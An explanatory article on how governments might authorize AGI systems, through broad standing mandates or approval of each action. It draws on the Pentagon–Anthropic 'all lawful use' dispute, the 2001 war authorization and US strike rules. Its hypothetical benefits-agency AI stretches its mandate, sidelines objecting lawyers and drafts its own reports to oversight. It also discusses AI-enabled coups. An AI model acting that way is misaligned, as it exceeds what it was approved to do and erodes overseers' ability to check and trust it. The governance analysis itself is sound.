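# Standing authorizations and per-action consent in national AGI operations

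## What is the difference between a standing authorization and per-action consent?

Under a standing authorization, a government approves work once, and that approval covers any number of later actions until it expires or someone withdraws it. Under per-action consent, the approver separately approves each operation or action of a specified kind before it happens. Legislatures, courts and armies have long used both, usually together. The choice gets harder with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI system that can do nearly all cognitive work at least as well as skilled people. An AGI could plan and carry out much of what a ministry now does, so a single standing authorization may cover a great deal of government work.

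A national AGI operation is work that a government gives to an AGI system under state authority, in a national project or through a contractor. No government is known to have run one under either standing authorizations or per-action consent. Claims about the two methods therefore rest on experience with human institutions, early work with less capable AI agents, and proposals.

### Mandates and joint consent

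A mandate is what the government has approved the system to pursue, including any limits. "Defend the government's computer networks" is a mandate without limits. "Defend the government's computer networks, inside the country, until June 30, without reading private mail" adds limits on territory, time and means. Neither mandate specifies how often the system must return for approval. Even under the second, the system could operate until June 30 without contacting the government again.

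Joint consent is approval that counts only if two or more independent people or institutions give it. Independence matters more than the number of signatures. If a minister can dismiss a deputy, approval from both is closer to one consent than two. Requiring joint consent is a separate choice from requiring consent for each action, though the two are easy to confuse because both sound like "more checks". For example, a president and a parliament can jointly sign a broad mandate and never look at it again, while a single official can approve every action alone.

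### Four levels at which to ask

Suppose a country tells an AGI system to defend its government networks. The head of government, a legislative committee or a judge could give or withhold consent to the goal, the plan, an operation or a single action. Once the goal is set, planning, choosing means and acting all count as execution.

The goal is to keep intruders out of government networks. The system's six-month plan is to replace old login software in every ministry, watch network traffic for intrusions, and trace any successful attack to its source and stop it there. An operation is one bounded piece of that plan. For example, after intruders enter the tax agency's network from servers rented in a neutral country, the system proposes to break into those servers this week and shut them down. An action is a single step with an effect outside the system's own reasoning, such as the command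 that wipes one server's disk at 3:10 a.m.

| Level | Head of government | Legislative committee | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Should an AGI system take over this job? | Should the state fund it and give it legal authority, and for how long? | Does any law allow the government to hand over this job? |
| Plan | Is tracing attacks abroad worth the diplomatic risk? | Does the plan stay within the purpose and the money voted? | Does watching officials' traffic comply with privacy law? |
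| Operation | May the system disable servers in this neutral country this week? | Is this the sort of operation that members meant to allow, and do they accept the risk of retaliation? | Does the evidence tie these servers to the break-in? |
| Single action | Wipe this disk now? | Wipe this disk now? | Does the evidence justify searching or wiping this one machine? |

The neutral country first appears in the third row. Whoever approved the goal approved "defense", and the possibility of a break-in abroad appeared only in the last few words of the plan. Asking for consent at a high level takes little effort, but the approver knows little about what will happen. At lower levels, the approver knows much more but has to answer many more requests.

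The approvers also differ in what they can usefully judge. Judges routinely weigh the evidence for a single search, but they have little basis for deciding whether the state should defend its networks with an AGI system. A committee can debate purpose, money and duration, but it is poorly suited to deciding about one disk in the middle of the night. Only the head of government can give some sort of answer in every row. This makes the head of government the convenient approver, which is a reason to want someone else's consent as well.

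### Two ends of a range

Everyday law has the same range. With a general power of attorney, a person lets an agent act in their name across nearly all their affairs. The agent can sell the house, the car and the shares without telling the owner first. At the other end, the agent only advises, and the owner signs each contract of sale. Most real arrangements fall between the two. The owner might let the agent sell one house, above a minimum price and before the end of the year, but insist on signing for any furniture worth more than a stated sum.

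Military orders vary in the same way. A standing order might require sentries to stop any vehicle that approaches the gate, every night, while a single command directs one sentry to stop one truck. An officer can combine the two, letting sentries stop and search vehicles on their own judgment but requiring them to call headquarters before anyone fires.

For the network-defense system, a comparable mixture would be a standing authorization to patch software and cut off infected computers inside the government's own network, with per-action consent for anything that touches a machine outside it. Per-action consent applies to actions "of a specified kind," so somebody has to list the actions that need fresh approval. Any action the drafters leave off the list stays under the standing authorization, so a short or careless list makes the arrangement broader, even if the rules look strict.

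Even strict per-action consent requires deciding what counts as one action. A system that sends ten thousand commands to disable one server could ask for approval ten thousand times, or once for the whole operation. Asking once is more manageable, but it makes the approval a small standing authorization for every command in the operation.

### What exists at the end of 2026

As of early December 2026, there is no public sign that the United States runs a national AGI project. Private companies build the leading American models. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) wrote that experts disagree about how likely a project under direct government control is, and proposed a board to approve such a project's key decisions. In 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a national AGI program modeled on the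 Manhattan Project.

People were still arguing about public control through 2026. R Street Institute argued against it in June in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and Ackerman demanded public ownership in October in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026). That demand would make little sense if the state already owned the companies, but it does not rule out a classified program and has no bearing on what China or any other state may be running.

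The Genesis Mission, a federal program that applies AI to scientific research, may be the closest thing to a shared national effort. According to the Townhall opinion column *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026), several leading developers have committed $2.4 billion in computing power to it. These commitments support a research program, which is very different from a government giving an AGI system a mandate.

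Military contracts for commercial models are closer to the subject. In July 2025 the Pentagon engaged Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI to develop AI workflows for national security missions, according to *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025). By the end of August 2026, xAI's and OpenAI's chatbots had joined Google's on the department's AI portal, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). Two weeks later, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) described early deployments of frontier models tuned for military use. MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* reported that the department has since stopped using Anthropic's products altogether, after a dispute over the department's demand that they be available for "all lawful uses".

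These models already do more than office work. *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, cites reports that Anthropic's Claude played a part in the American raid on Nicolás Maduro in Venezuela and helped with targeting against Iran. Forethought adds that no rules specifically govern general-purpose systems in the US military, and that government contracts often forbid the vendor to retain any data, which makes it harder for the company to notice misuse. A national AGI operation could therefore begin without anyone deciding to start one. If the models under contract become capable enough, the government will be running such an operation through its contractors, and the purchase agreement may be its only written mandate.

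A recent White House accord does not fill this gap, because all its reported commitments concern how companies supervise their own models, not who inside government must approve what a model does for the state. President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the voluntary accord on September 29, 2026. The companies promised internal controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee to read the auditors' reports, according to WSVN's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it lacks the force of federal law and carries no penalties, according to Outlook India's *Trump Says AI Deal Is ‘Morally Binding’, Urges Tech Giants To ‘Self-Police’*. At a meeting on December 3, the companies agreed to hire the auditor by the end of the year and to aim for a first board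 review of compliance by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

The other initiative is the "Super Intelligence Force", a coordinating task force that Trump announced on October 4 under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* noted that it will not function as an AI research laboratory and that it has 120 days to report on risks, opportunities and the federal role. Its charter directs it to review AI risks and incident reporting, and to recommend better federal responses under existing authorities, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*, which drew on the Wall Street Journal's reporting. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported that the task force answers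 to the president and his chief of staff. The members named in that report include no legislator or judge, so only the first column of the running example's table is represented.

### The two dangers

The case for asking for consent before each action often starts from the fact that a leader's broad order to an army or a ministry works only if many people go along with it. Forethought points to South Korea in 2024, where several commanders refused orders during a constitutional crisis and so probably averted something worse. Officials can also stall, and a large bureaucracy is slow even when everyone in it is willing. If AI systems that carry out instructions replace those people, one approval at the top may be enough, and the first danger is that this leaves the leader without any check. Making the AI reliably obedient does not help, since Forethought fears exactly this case, in which a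 leader uses an obedient system to stage a coup.

This is an inference from human institutions, and South Korea is a single case, but the government's purchasing gives it some support. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, used records obtained in a lawsuit to report that the US military wanted a tool with "minimal refusal rates". One innocent explanation is that commercial models refuse legitimate military questions, which soldiers find useless. Whatever the reason, if neither a human subordinate nor the model is likely to refuse, any refusal has to come from an approver whom the rules deliberately require.

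The opposite danger is that a state that must always ask for consent cannot act in time. At ten past three, the intruders are copying the tax agency's files while the judge is asleep, and the committee doesn't meet until Tuesday. Each approval also takes attention from people who have little to spare, and each extra approver is one more person who knows about a secret operation. Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", and officials who share that view will see every required signature as a loss. Forethought, which wants more constraints on government AI, partly concedes the point. It accepts that some of its rules may slow adoption, and that protecting a democracy does little good if the democracy then loses to a foreign rival.

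Joint consent requires a second independent approver, which makes it harder for one leader to misuse the system but adds another person who may be unreachable at three in the morning. A consent rule that is too strict can also lead to the open-ended mandate that its drafters wanted to avoid. Officials who find constant asking unworkable can request one broad approval to cover everything, probably during an emergency, when refusing is hardest.

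## How can one approval license unlimited later actions?

A broad mandate covers every action that fits its words, and its approvers cannot list those actions in advance. Suppose a legislature and a minister jointly give an AGI system the mandate "run this agency". The agency pays housing benefits and keeps its existing legal powers. Before the vote, members ask about the backlog of claims, the cost and the error rate, and get good answers. Over the next year, the system takes six actions that nobody raised in that debate.

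### Six actions from three words

| Later action | Why it fits "run this agency" | What the approvers had in mind |
|---|---|---|
| Merges the claims database with tax, land and border records | An agency that pays benefits has to check claims | A clerk looking up one claimant in one register |
| Moves the lawyers who review disputed decisions to the call center | Managers assign staff | Shorter waits on the phone |
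| Ranks all two million claimants and chooses whom to investigate | Every benefits agency picks cases to inspect | Inspectors following up a few thousand tips a year |
| Demands bank statements from every claimant in one week | The law has allowed such demands for decades | An occasional demand in a serious fraud case |
| Rewrites the guidance on who belongs to a "household" | Agencies issue guidance to apply the law | Tidier forms |
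| Drafts the agency's answers to the committee that oversees it | Answering the legislature is one of the agency's duties | A civil servant writing the answers |

The approvers never weighed any of these six actions. Joint consent didn't help, because both approvers had consented to the same three words. Each action could be good management, and merged records do catch fraud and spare honest claimants some paperwork. But the combined effect is large. The system has searched the finances of two million households, changed who qualifies for help, moved the lawyers most likely to object, and written the account the legislature uses to judge it. Privacy law might forbid the merger, but that limit would come from a statute outside the mandate, and a court would probably enforce it after the merger.

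O'Keefe (2026), in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, considers a similar case in law enforcement. An AI system combines information that several agencies already hold lawfully, from mortgage applications to public camera footage, with data the government buys. It identifies possible crimes, obtains warrants and decides whether to recommend prosecution. O'Keefe expects such a system to find thousands of crimes that nobody had noticed. A malicious government could use it against opponents and spare its allies, and defendants would struggle to prove the government had singled them out.

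In both cases, the legal powers existed before the AI system did. Agencies leave many such powers mostly unused because they have far too few staff to use them on everyone, a limit that no law mentions. *All Lawful Use*, an anonymous guest essay on the American blog Astral Codex Ten, makes this point about data that the government buys from companies. Officials may lawfully analyze most of it, but they would need an AI system to read a month of a whole country's messages and find the disloyal.

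### The five steps

The first step from the three words to the six actions is that approving a goal implies approving the means that serve it. Nobody can pay benefits accurately without checking claims, so approval to run the agency covers checking them. Approval to check claims then covers the merger, unless a rule forbids it. A more capable system also finds means its approvers would never have thought of.

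Whoever carries out a mandate is the first to decide what its words cover. If the system takes "checking claims" to include border records, it acts on that reading the same afternoon, while a judge might consider the question a year later, if somebody sues. Even human interpretations can differ greatly from ordinary usage. According to Astral Codex Ten, American officials use "gathering" to mean filling a database and "collecting" to mean searching it. That is how a director of national intelligence could deny under oath that the National Security Agency (NSA) collected data on millions of Americans.

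Third, the system becomes more capable while the wording of the authorization stays the same. Anthropic won a two-year Pentagon agreement in July 2025. Nine months later it announced Mythos, a model so good at finding software weaknesses that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, called it "a separate national security moment", according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Officials did handle Mythos separately, but a mandate covering "the system", whatever the model, would not have required them to. These products also normally improve by being replaced. Anthropic cannot update Claude like ordinary software and has to train a new model instead, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon tests each new model before using it, but it can test whether a model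 works without reconsidering what the government should use it for.

Then AI replaces the officials who could refuse an order, as the South Korean commanders did, or report it to a journalist. According to O'Keefe, officials sometimes resist because their values differ from the president's, they have their own duty to obey the law, and they lack many of his legal protections, so an illegal order puts them at personal risk. The threat of prison or disgrace doesn't deter an AI system, and unless a rule requires otherwise, a government could build it to obey every order.

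The possibility that people will refuse orders can restrain a leader even when nobody refuses. Astral Codex Ten argues that fear of disobedient soldiers is enough to make strongmen consider public opinion. It also cites the Justice Department officials who threatened to resign over the Bush administration's warrantless collection of phone and internet records. Some of them didn't know what the program was and assumed it must be very bad.

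Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) take this reasoning to its extreme in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a Forethought report. In their scenario, a leader with a workforce of AI systems loyal to him or her alone could replace strikers and even former allies. This assumes AI far more capable than today's, able to replace soldiers as well as clerks.

Officials can also use refusal to stall lawful policies that voters chose. Developers can train AI systems to refuse too. O'Keefe has argued that government AI should follow the law, but he concedes that clever systems will find gaps in any law and that using a gap is legal by definition. In the benefits example, a system that refused only illegal orders might well carry out all six actions.

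The last step is that copies of one AI system would mostly interpret a word like "household" the same way and apply that reading to every family on the same day. Five hundred human inspectors understand the word in slightly different ways, and a harsh reading by one of them hurts only the families on that inspector's list. Davidson and colleagues estimate that by 2030, AI companies could run between one million and ten billion copies of a human-level system, if such systems use computing power as efficiently as the brain does. Even the low end of that range exceeds the staff of almost any ministry. A shared reading does treat like cases alike, and one correction can fix every copy, but someone has to notice the mistake first, and fewer people remain to do so.

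### O'Keefe's scalable subordinates

O'Keefe's argument about what he calls "scalable subordinates" draws on both the loss of employees who can refuse orders and the ability to copy AI systems. The US Senate confirms the heads of departments but not most of their employees. He argues that this made sense because senators have no time to vet everyone and one wicked employee can do only limited damage. If a few AI systems come to do nearly all of a department's work, their design matters at least as much as the choice of its head. If the Senate still vetted only the head, it would not examine the systems doing most of the work. He concludes that Congress should approve such systems before the government uses them in the functions most open to abuse.

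The argument is much weaker if a department uses many models from rival suppliers and people still decide the cases, because then no single design matters as much as the department's head, and the old division holds up better. The argument also assumes that human officials restrain presidents. They sometimes do, but nobody can count the abuses that leaders never tried because they expected officials to refuse.

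### Haven't agencies always had broad mandates?

Legislatures have long given agencies vague instructions, such as to protect public health, and officials have always worked out the details. A skeptic could fairly ask why an AI system should need tighter instructions than a ministry.

The skeptic is right about means and interpretation. Human agencies also choose means that their mandates don't list, and they interpret those mandates before any court does. Even without AI, presidents greatly stretched the 2001 Authorization for Use of Military Force.

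Before AGI, agencies also gained capacity after approval, acquiring telephones, computers and databases without asking for a new mandate each time. But doing much more work usually meant hiring more people, and legislatures vote on the money for that. A better model at the same price lets an agency do more work without a vote.

The loss of people's ability to refuse is the newest part. It has small precedents, such as speed cameras, which have fined drivers for decades without an officer's discretion, but no government is known to have automated most of a ministry. A circular telling every office to apply a rule the same way is a precedent for parallel copies, but thousands of people still have to read it, and some will object or quietly ignore it.

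Broad mandates were tolerable in the past partly because agencies were slow, short of staff and full of people with consciences and careers to protect. An AGI system could remove all of those limits without any change to the wording of a mandate, so the history of broad mandates is less reassuring than it looks. A government that kept people in decision-making posts would keep much of the old protection but lose some speed.

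### The dispute over "all lawful use"

The closest current case is the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. The facts in this paragraph and the next come from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, which treated them as undisputed. From March 2025, the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work, under terms that were looser than those for ordinary customers and already allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. That fall, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every remaining restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. It argued that Claude could not yet reliably carry out autonomous warfare, and that existing surveillance law did not anticipate what AI can do.

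On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every Pentagon contract for AI services. He later gave Anthropic until February 27 to agree. When it refused, President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk", a label the government normally reserves for firms tied to foreign adversaries.

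Permission for "all lawful uses" is a standing authorization. It covers any use that no law forbids, including uses that only the next model will make possible, and the Pentagon is the first to decide what the law allows.

OpenAI reached its own agreement on the day of Anthropic's deadline. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes a clause permitting "all lawful purposes" and lists three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions. The company said it would enforce them by running the models only in the cloud, using its own safety software, and involving cleared staff.

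The weapons clause is narrower than the red line because it stops the system from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic's* noted that the public pledge by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, closely followed existing Pentagon policy and stopped short of Anthropic's ban. As Astral Codex Ten pointed out, that policy calls for "appropriate" human judgment without defining the term, and the Pentagon can rewrite the policy. OpenAI answers that its contract fixes the laws and policies as they stood at signing, but Astral Codex Ten doubts that contract law works this way. The published clause gives a date for the weapons directive but not for "applicable law".

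On March 2, the two sides added a ban on intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including surveillance with data bought from companies, and OpenAI said that the NSA would need a separate agreement. This met one of the essay's main complaints. The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" could still allow officials to pick up data on Americans while looking for something else.

Other companies accepted similar wording. In an announcement reposted on Campfyre, the Pentagon named eight companies that would put AI on its classified networks for "lawful operational use": SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle.

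The earlier contracts were broad as well. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) draws on more than 400 pages of documents about the Pentagon's four July 2025 deals with AI companies, each worth up to $200 million. The companies agreed to build prototypes to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making", a description that covers almost anything an army does.

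The clause about "minimal refusal rates" comes from the same set of papers, and it is disputed whether the signed contract includes it. OpenAI told Biddle that it rejected the wording and that the signed contract omits it. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation. The Pentagon now says the phrase appears in no active contract with OpenAI. In the later contract for classified networks, the Pentagon blacked out the whole passage under the same heading, so outsiders cannot check whether the phrase appears there.

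### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth's department had designated Anthropic under two statutes, and the company challenged each designation in a different court. According to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026), Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco granted a preliminary injunction on March 26, 2026, finding that Anthropic would probably win. On August 27, she ruled for the company on most of its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for public criticism, and had misused a statute about sabotage by adversaries. She also wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

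In April, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, declined to suspend the other designation because it was unwilling to manage how the military obtains "vital AI technology during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On September 25 it upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that Anthropic could train its restrictions into Claude, so that a defense system might "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, objecting that a contractor would now have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being labeled a national security threat.

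Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the two rulings are compatible because the statute in the San Francisco case concerns an "adversary", while the one in Washington covers "any person". The judges also saw the facts differently. Lin found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its usage policy and could not alter a model once the Pentagon had it. Katsas put more weight on what the company could build into a model before delivery, and noted that Claude had already declined tasks for government users. Lin described only one such refusal, and the health agency involved had been using the ordinary commercial version.

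If the appeals ruling stands, the Pentagon may treat a model's trained refusals as a security risk, which gives every supplier a reason to remove them. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on October 13. It argued that the ruling had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that reaches every contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The administration opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, with the request still undecided, Morse predicted that the full court would probably take the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings that favored the executive (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

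### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon has a better argument than Hegseth's talk of "arrogance and betrayal" suggests. Voters elect a president, who commands the armed forces under laws that Congress writes and courts apply. Anthropic's directors are not elected, so if they can forbid a lawful use, a private firm can overrule the public on a question of war. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* (2026) reported that Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, made this point in April, when he said that operational control belongs to the commander in chief and the department, "not a tech company". A new owner could also change the firm's red lines, and its rivals could draw different ones, so the limits on American forces would vary by supplier.

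Commanders also need to know before an operation that their software will work. In a court declaration, Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon in December 2025 that it would have to call them in real time for an exception to a red line. That would be per-action consent from a private company, possibly in the middle of an attack. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier selling the military a critical tool and keeping control over its lawful uses. Some critics of military AI share the worry. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute told Biddle that companies were gaining power over wartime decisions that should belong to the state.

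Anthropic accepted part of this, saying that military decisions belong to the Pentagon and offering to help the department move to another supplier. Lin found no evidence that the company had sought any operational role beyond its usage policy. Michael has also described the restrictions more broadly than the court record does. According to Freedom Bunker, he said on November 20 that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, but in the court record the company insisted on two bans.

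Still, the Pentagon is right that a company is a poor choice to approve military operations, but that does not mean the Pentagon should need no outside approval. Congress wrote much of the relevant law before these systems existed, and Astral Codex Ten found only Pentagon policy on autonomous weapons. Without the supplier's restrictions, the department that wants to use the system also decides whether the use is lawful, and a court may never hear of it. A legislature or a judge could give or refuse consent with more authority than any supplier.

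## What happened when governments approved broad mandates, and when they approved each operation?

The United States has used both broad mandates and operation-by-operation approval since 2001. Congress gave the president a broad mandate for war, and within days the president gave the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) a broad mandate to detain people. Later presidents tightened and loosened the approval rules for airstrikes outside war zones and hacking operations abroad, so the periods before and after these changes can be roughly compared. In all four cases people did the planning and made the decisions, and much of the record remains secret.

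### The 2001 war authorization

On September 14, 2001, three days after the attacks on New York and Washington, the Senate voted 98 to 0 and the House 420 to 1 to let President George W. Bush use force against those responsible, according to *Congress Authorizes President to Use All Necessary Force* (2001). Barbara Lee, a California Democrat, cast the only vote against. The core of Congress's *Authorization for Use of Military Force* is a single sentence that permits "all necessary and appropriate force against those nations, organizations, or persons he determines" carried out or aided the attacks, or harbored the people who did. Its stated purpose is to prevent further terrorism by the same parties.

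Those words are narrower than "defend national security", because they cover only enemies connected to one event. But they set no end date, name no country or organization, and don't limit the number of troops or operations. The phrase "he determines" also lets the president decide whom the sentence covers. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 normally requires a president who sends forces into hostilities to withdraw them after 60 days unless Congress approves, and a further clause of the 2001 law gave that approval in advance for everything the law covered.

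Twenty years later, Savell (2021), of Brown University's Costs of War project, found in *The 2001 Authorization for Use of Military Force* that the executive branch had cited the law for counterterrorism operations in 22 countries. That figure probably undercounts the countries where Americans fought, because some official reports named only regions, and the citations omit Mali and Tunisia, where Savell found clear evidence of hostilities. The reports also left out how many operations took place in each country, so the count doesn't distinguish a single raid from years of bombing. The United States ran what it called counterterrorism operations in 85 countries between 2018 and 2020, but some of them rested on other legal authorities.

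Presidents also used the law against organizations that could not have planned the attacks. In December 2025, the Heritage Foundation's *The Day America Finally Closed the Book on the Iraq Wars* described it as still the primary statutory authority for targeting al-Qaeda, ISIS and "associated forces". The sentence that Congress passed does not contain the phrase "associated forces", and ISIS took its present name more than a decade after the vote. A reasonable defense of the extension is that ISIS grew out of al-Qaeda's branch in Iraq, and a war authorization that lapsed whenever an enemy split or renamed itself would be useless. But that branch formed only after the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, so applying the 2001 text to the targets of 2025 depends on several steps that Congress never voted on.

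Congress did withdraw two other war authorizations in 2025, the ones it had passed against Iraq in 1991 and 2002. Kheel's *Congress inches toward reclaiming war powers with AUMF repeals* (Roll Call, 2025) reports that President Trump signed the repeal on December 18 as part of the annual defense bill. It also notes that Congress had not repealed a war authorization since 1971, when it withdrew the Gulf of Tonkin resolution, the legal basis for the Vietnam War. Both Iraq laws had long outlived their purpose, since Iraqi troops left Kuwait in February 1991 and Iraq executed Saddam Hussein in 2006. Even so, the White House's 2017 rules for strikes on terrorists listed the 2002 law among the president's principal authorities to use force.

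The repeal did not change the 2001 law, and Heritage expected no effect on how that law was used. Roll Call contrasted the quiet repeal with lawmakers' failed attempts to halt strikes on alleged drug boats in the Caribbean and Pacific, or to prevent strikes on Venezuela. Lawmakers found it much easier to cancel mandates that nobody relied on than to restrain a campaign already under way. An expiry date might have forced an earlier vote on the 2001 law, but the result would not necessarily have been different.

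The broad wording of the 2001 law made the fighting that followed easier, because it gave presidents a ready legal basis each time and none had to ask Congress again. But the boat strikes went ahead without any vote in Congress to authorize them, which suggests that presidents would have fought in some of the 22 countries even without the law, on their own claimed powers.

### Covert action after September 2001

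Covert action is activity abroad in which the government intends to hide its role. Section 503 of the National Security Act requires the president to approve it in a written "finding" that the action supports identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. In an emergency, the president may decide first and put the finding in writing within 48 hours, but a finding cannot retroactively approve an action that has already happened. The president must also inform the congressional intelligence committees or, in exceptional cases, only a few congressional leaders.

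On paper this is a demanding form of consent, but the statute does not specify how broad a finding may be. A finding can cover a single operation in one city or a worldwide program with no end date.

On September 17, 2001, President Bush signed a memorandum of notification, a document that changes or extends an earlier presidential finding. It gave the CIA "broad authority to detain suspected terrorists", according to the Levin Center's *Portraits in Oversight* (2024). The agency had to work out the details itself. Senior officers of its counterterrorism center met on September 26 to discuss their new powers to capture and detain, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's later report on the program, which appears in court papers as the ACLU's *Decl. of Dror Ladin Exhibit 14* (2016). Two days later, a lawyer at the center recorded several policy decisions in an email. Over the next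 month, officers considered at least five countries as hosts for detention sites.

The *Timeline of CIA Detention and Interrogation Program* (2014) records the events that followed. In February 2002 Bush signed a memorandum stating that the Geneva Conventions did not apply to the global conflict with al-Qaeda. That spring, FBI and CIA officers jointly questioned Abu Zubaydah, whom the CIA had taken into custody after his capture in Pakistan. In June the CIA put him in isolation for 47 days, and the FBI never returned to the site. On August 1 the Justice Department approved harsher methods. In less than a year, a power to detain people had grown into a program of coercive interrogation. The CIA confirmed in 2015 that the September 17 memorandum had authorized the program, according to an ACLU records request (2015).

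Narrower consent might have stopped the CIA's coercive interrogations. In the foreword to its report, the Senate Intelligence Committee noted that the CIA had concluded from its own experience before 2001 that coercive interrogation "will probably result in false answers". If the president had needed to approve interrogation separately, someone would have had an occasion to raise that experience.

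The evidence that asking for approval more often can fail to prevent abuse is stronger, though. The Levin Center summarizes two Senate investigations, which traced the abuse of detainees to "deliberate decisions by senior U.S. officials" and rejected the idea that a few people acting on their own were responsible. Justice Department lawyers reviewed and approved particular methods before the CIA used them. Asking more often does little good if the people asked want to say yes, and in this case they all worked for the same president.

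This is also only one program, begun in the week after nearly 3,000 people died. Findings that stayed narrow and worked as the law intended are likely to remain secret, so the public record probably overrepresents failures.

### Strikes outside war zones

Presidents changed the approval rules for strikes several times, so this case is the best test of the two methods. The stricter versions did not require the president to approve every strike, although journalists often describe them that way.

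The White House's *Procedures for Approving Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets* (2013) required an agency to write an operational plan before killing or capturing terrorists outside areas of active hostilities. The plan had to state its objectives, duration, international legal basis and the aircraft or other assets involved. After several rounds of review, the president approved or rejected it.

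Each named person then went through a separate process. The agency wrote a profile, including any gaps and contradictions in the intelligence. Its lawyers reviewed the proposal and consulted the Justice Department, and the deputy heads of eight departments and agencies considered whether to recommend it. If the department heads all agreed, the head of the proposing agency could approve the killing after notifying the president, but could not delegate that decision. The president decided personally if the target was American or if the department heads disagreed. The agency used its internal process under the plan for targets that were not named people, such as a vehicle bomb.

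An older practice came closer to requiring consent for each strike. CBS News' *Trump eases rules on military raids and airstrikes* describes a leaked study of drone strikes in Yemen and Somalia in 2011 and 2012, when commanders needed seven decision makers, including the president, to agree, and any one of them could stop the operation. The country where the strike would take place also had to agree, and the president could not dismiss that approver.

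The rules that followed moved the point of consent up and down:

| Rules | What the president approves | Who approves a target | Report after a strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Each operational plan, and named targets who are American or disputed | The agency head, with unanimous department heads, for a named person; the agency for other targets | Within 48 hours |
| 2017 | "Operating principles" for a group not yet approved, and in other cases that are partly secret | Whoever holds the authority that the principles delegate | Within 14 days of the end of an operation or campaign, or when it comes up for renewal |
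| 2022 | Each country plan, each named person, and exceptions | The president, in most cases | Preliminary within 48 hours, formal within seven days |
| 2025 | Unclear; no White House approval for strikes on designated groups | Senior commanders | Not reported |

The White House's *Principles, Standards, and Procedures for Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets* (2017) made the biggest change by letting one approval cover "a persistent campaign of direct action". An agency's proposal had to state the expected tempo of operations and the level at which officers could approve them, but it no longer had to distinguish named leaders from other targets. Some of the protection for civilians survived, because the new rules still called for "near certainty" that a strike would not injure or kill noncombatants. A government can therefore stop requiring consent to each target while keeping a strict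 standard for each strike, but then the people who want to strike also decide whether they have met the standard.

President Biden's administration reversed course in 2022. Kokotakis (2023) summarized the new rules as requiring the president's permission for strikes on suspected militants outside Iraq and Syria. The White House's *Presidential Policy Memorandum Governing Direct Action Counterterrorism Operations* mostly tied that permission to named individuals. Once the president approved a target, an operating agency could strike that person at any time until the next annual review if it followed its country plan. Each approval was in effect a standing authorization to kill one person. To strike anyone or anything else, an agency needed an exception from the president, either in advance as part of the country plan or case by case.

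The 2022 rules also had two exceptions. They did not stop agencies from using force in self-defense, including the defense of foreign partners under attack. The president could also exempt operations in a whole country by declaring it an area of active hostilities.

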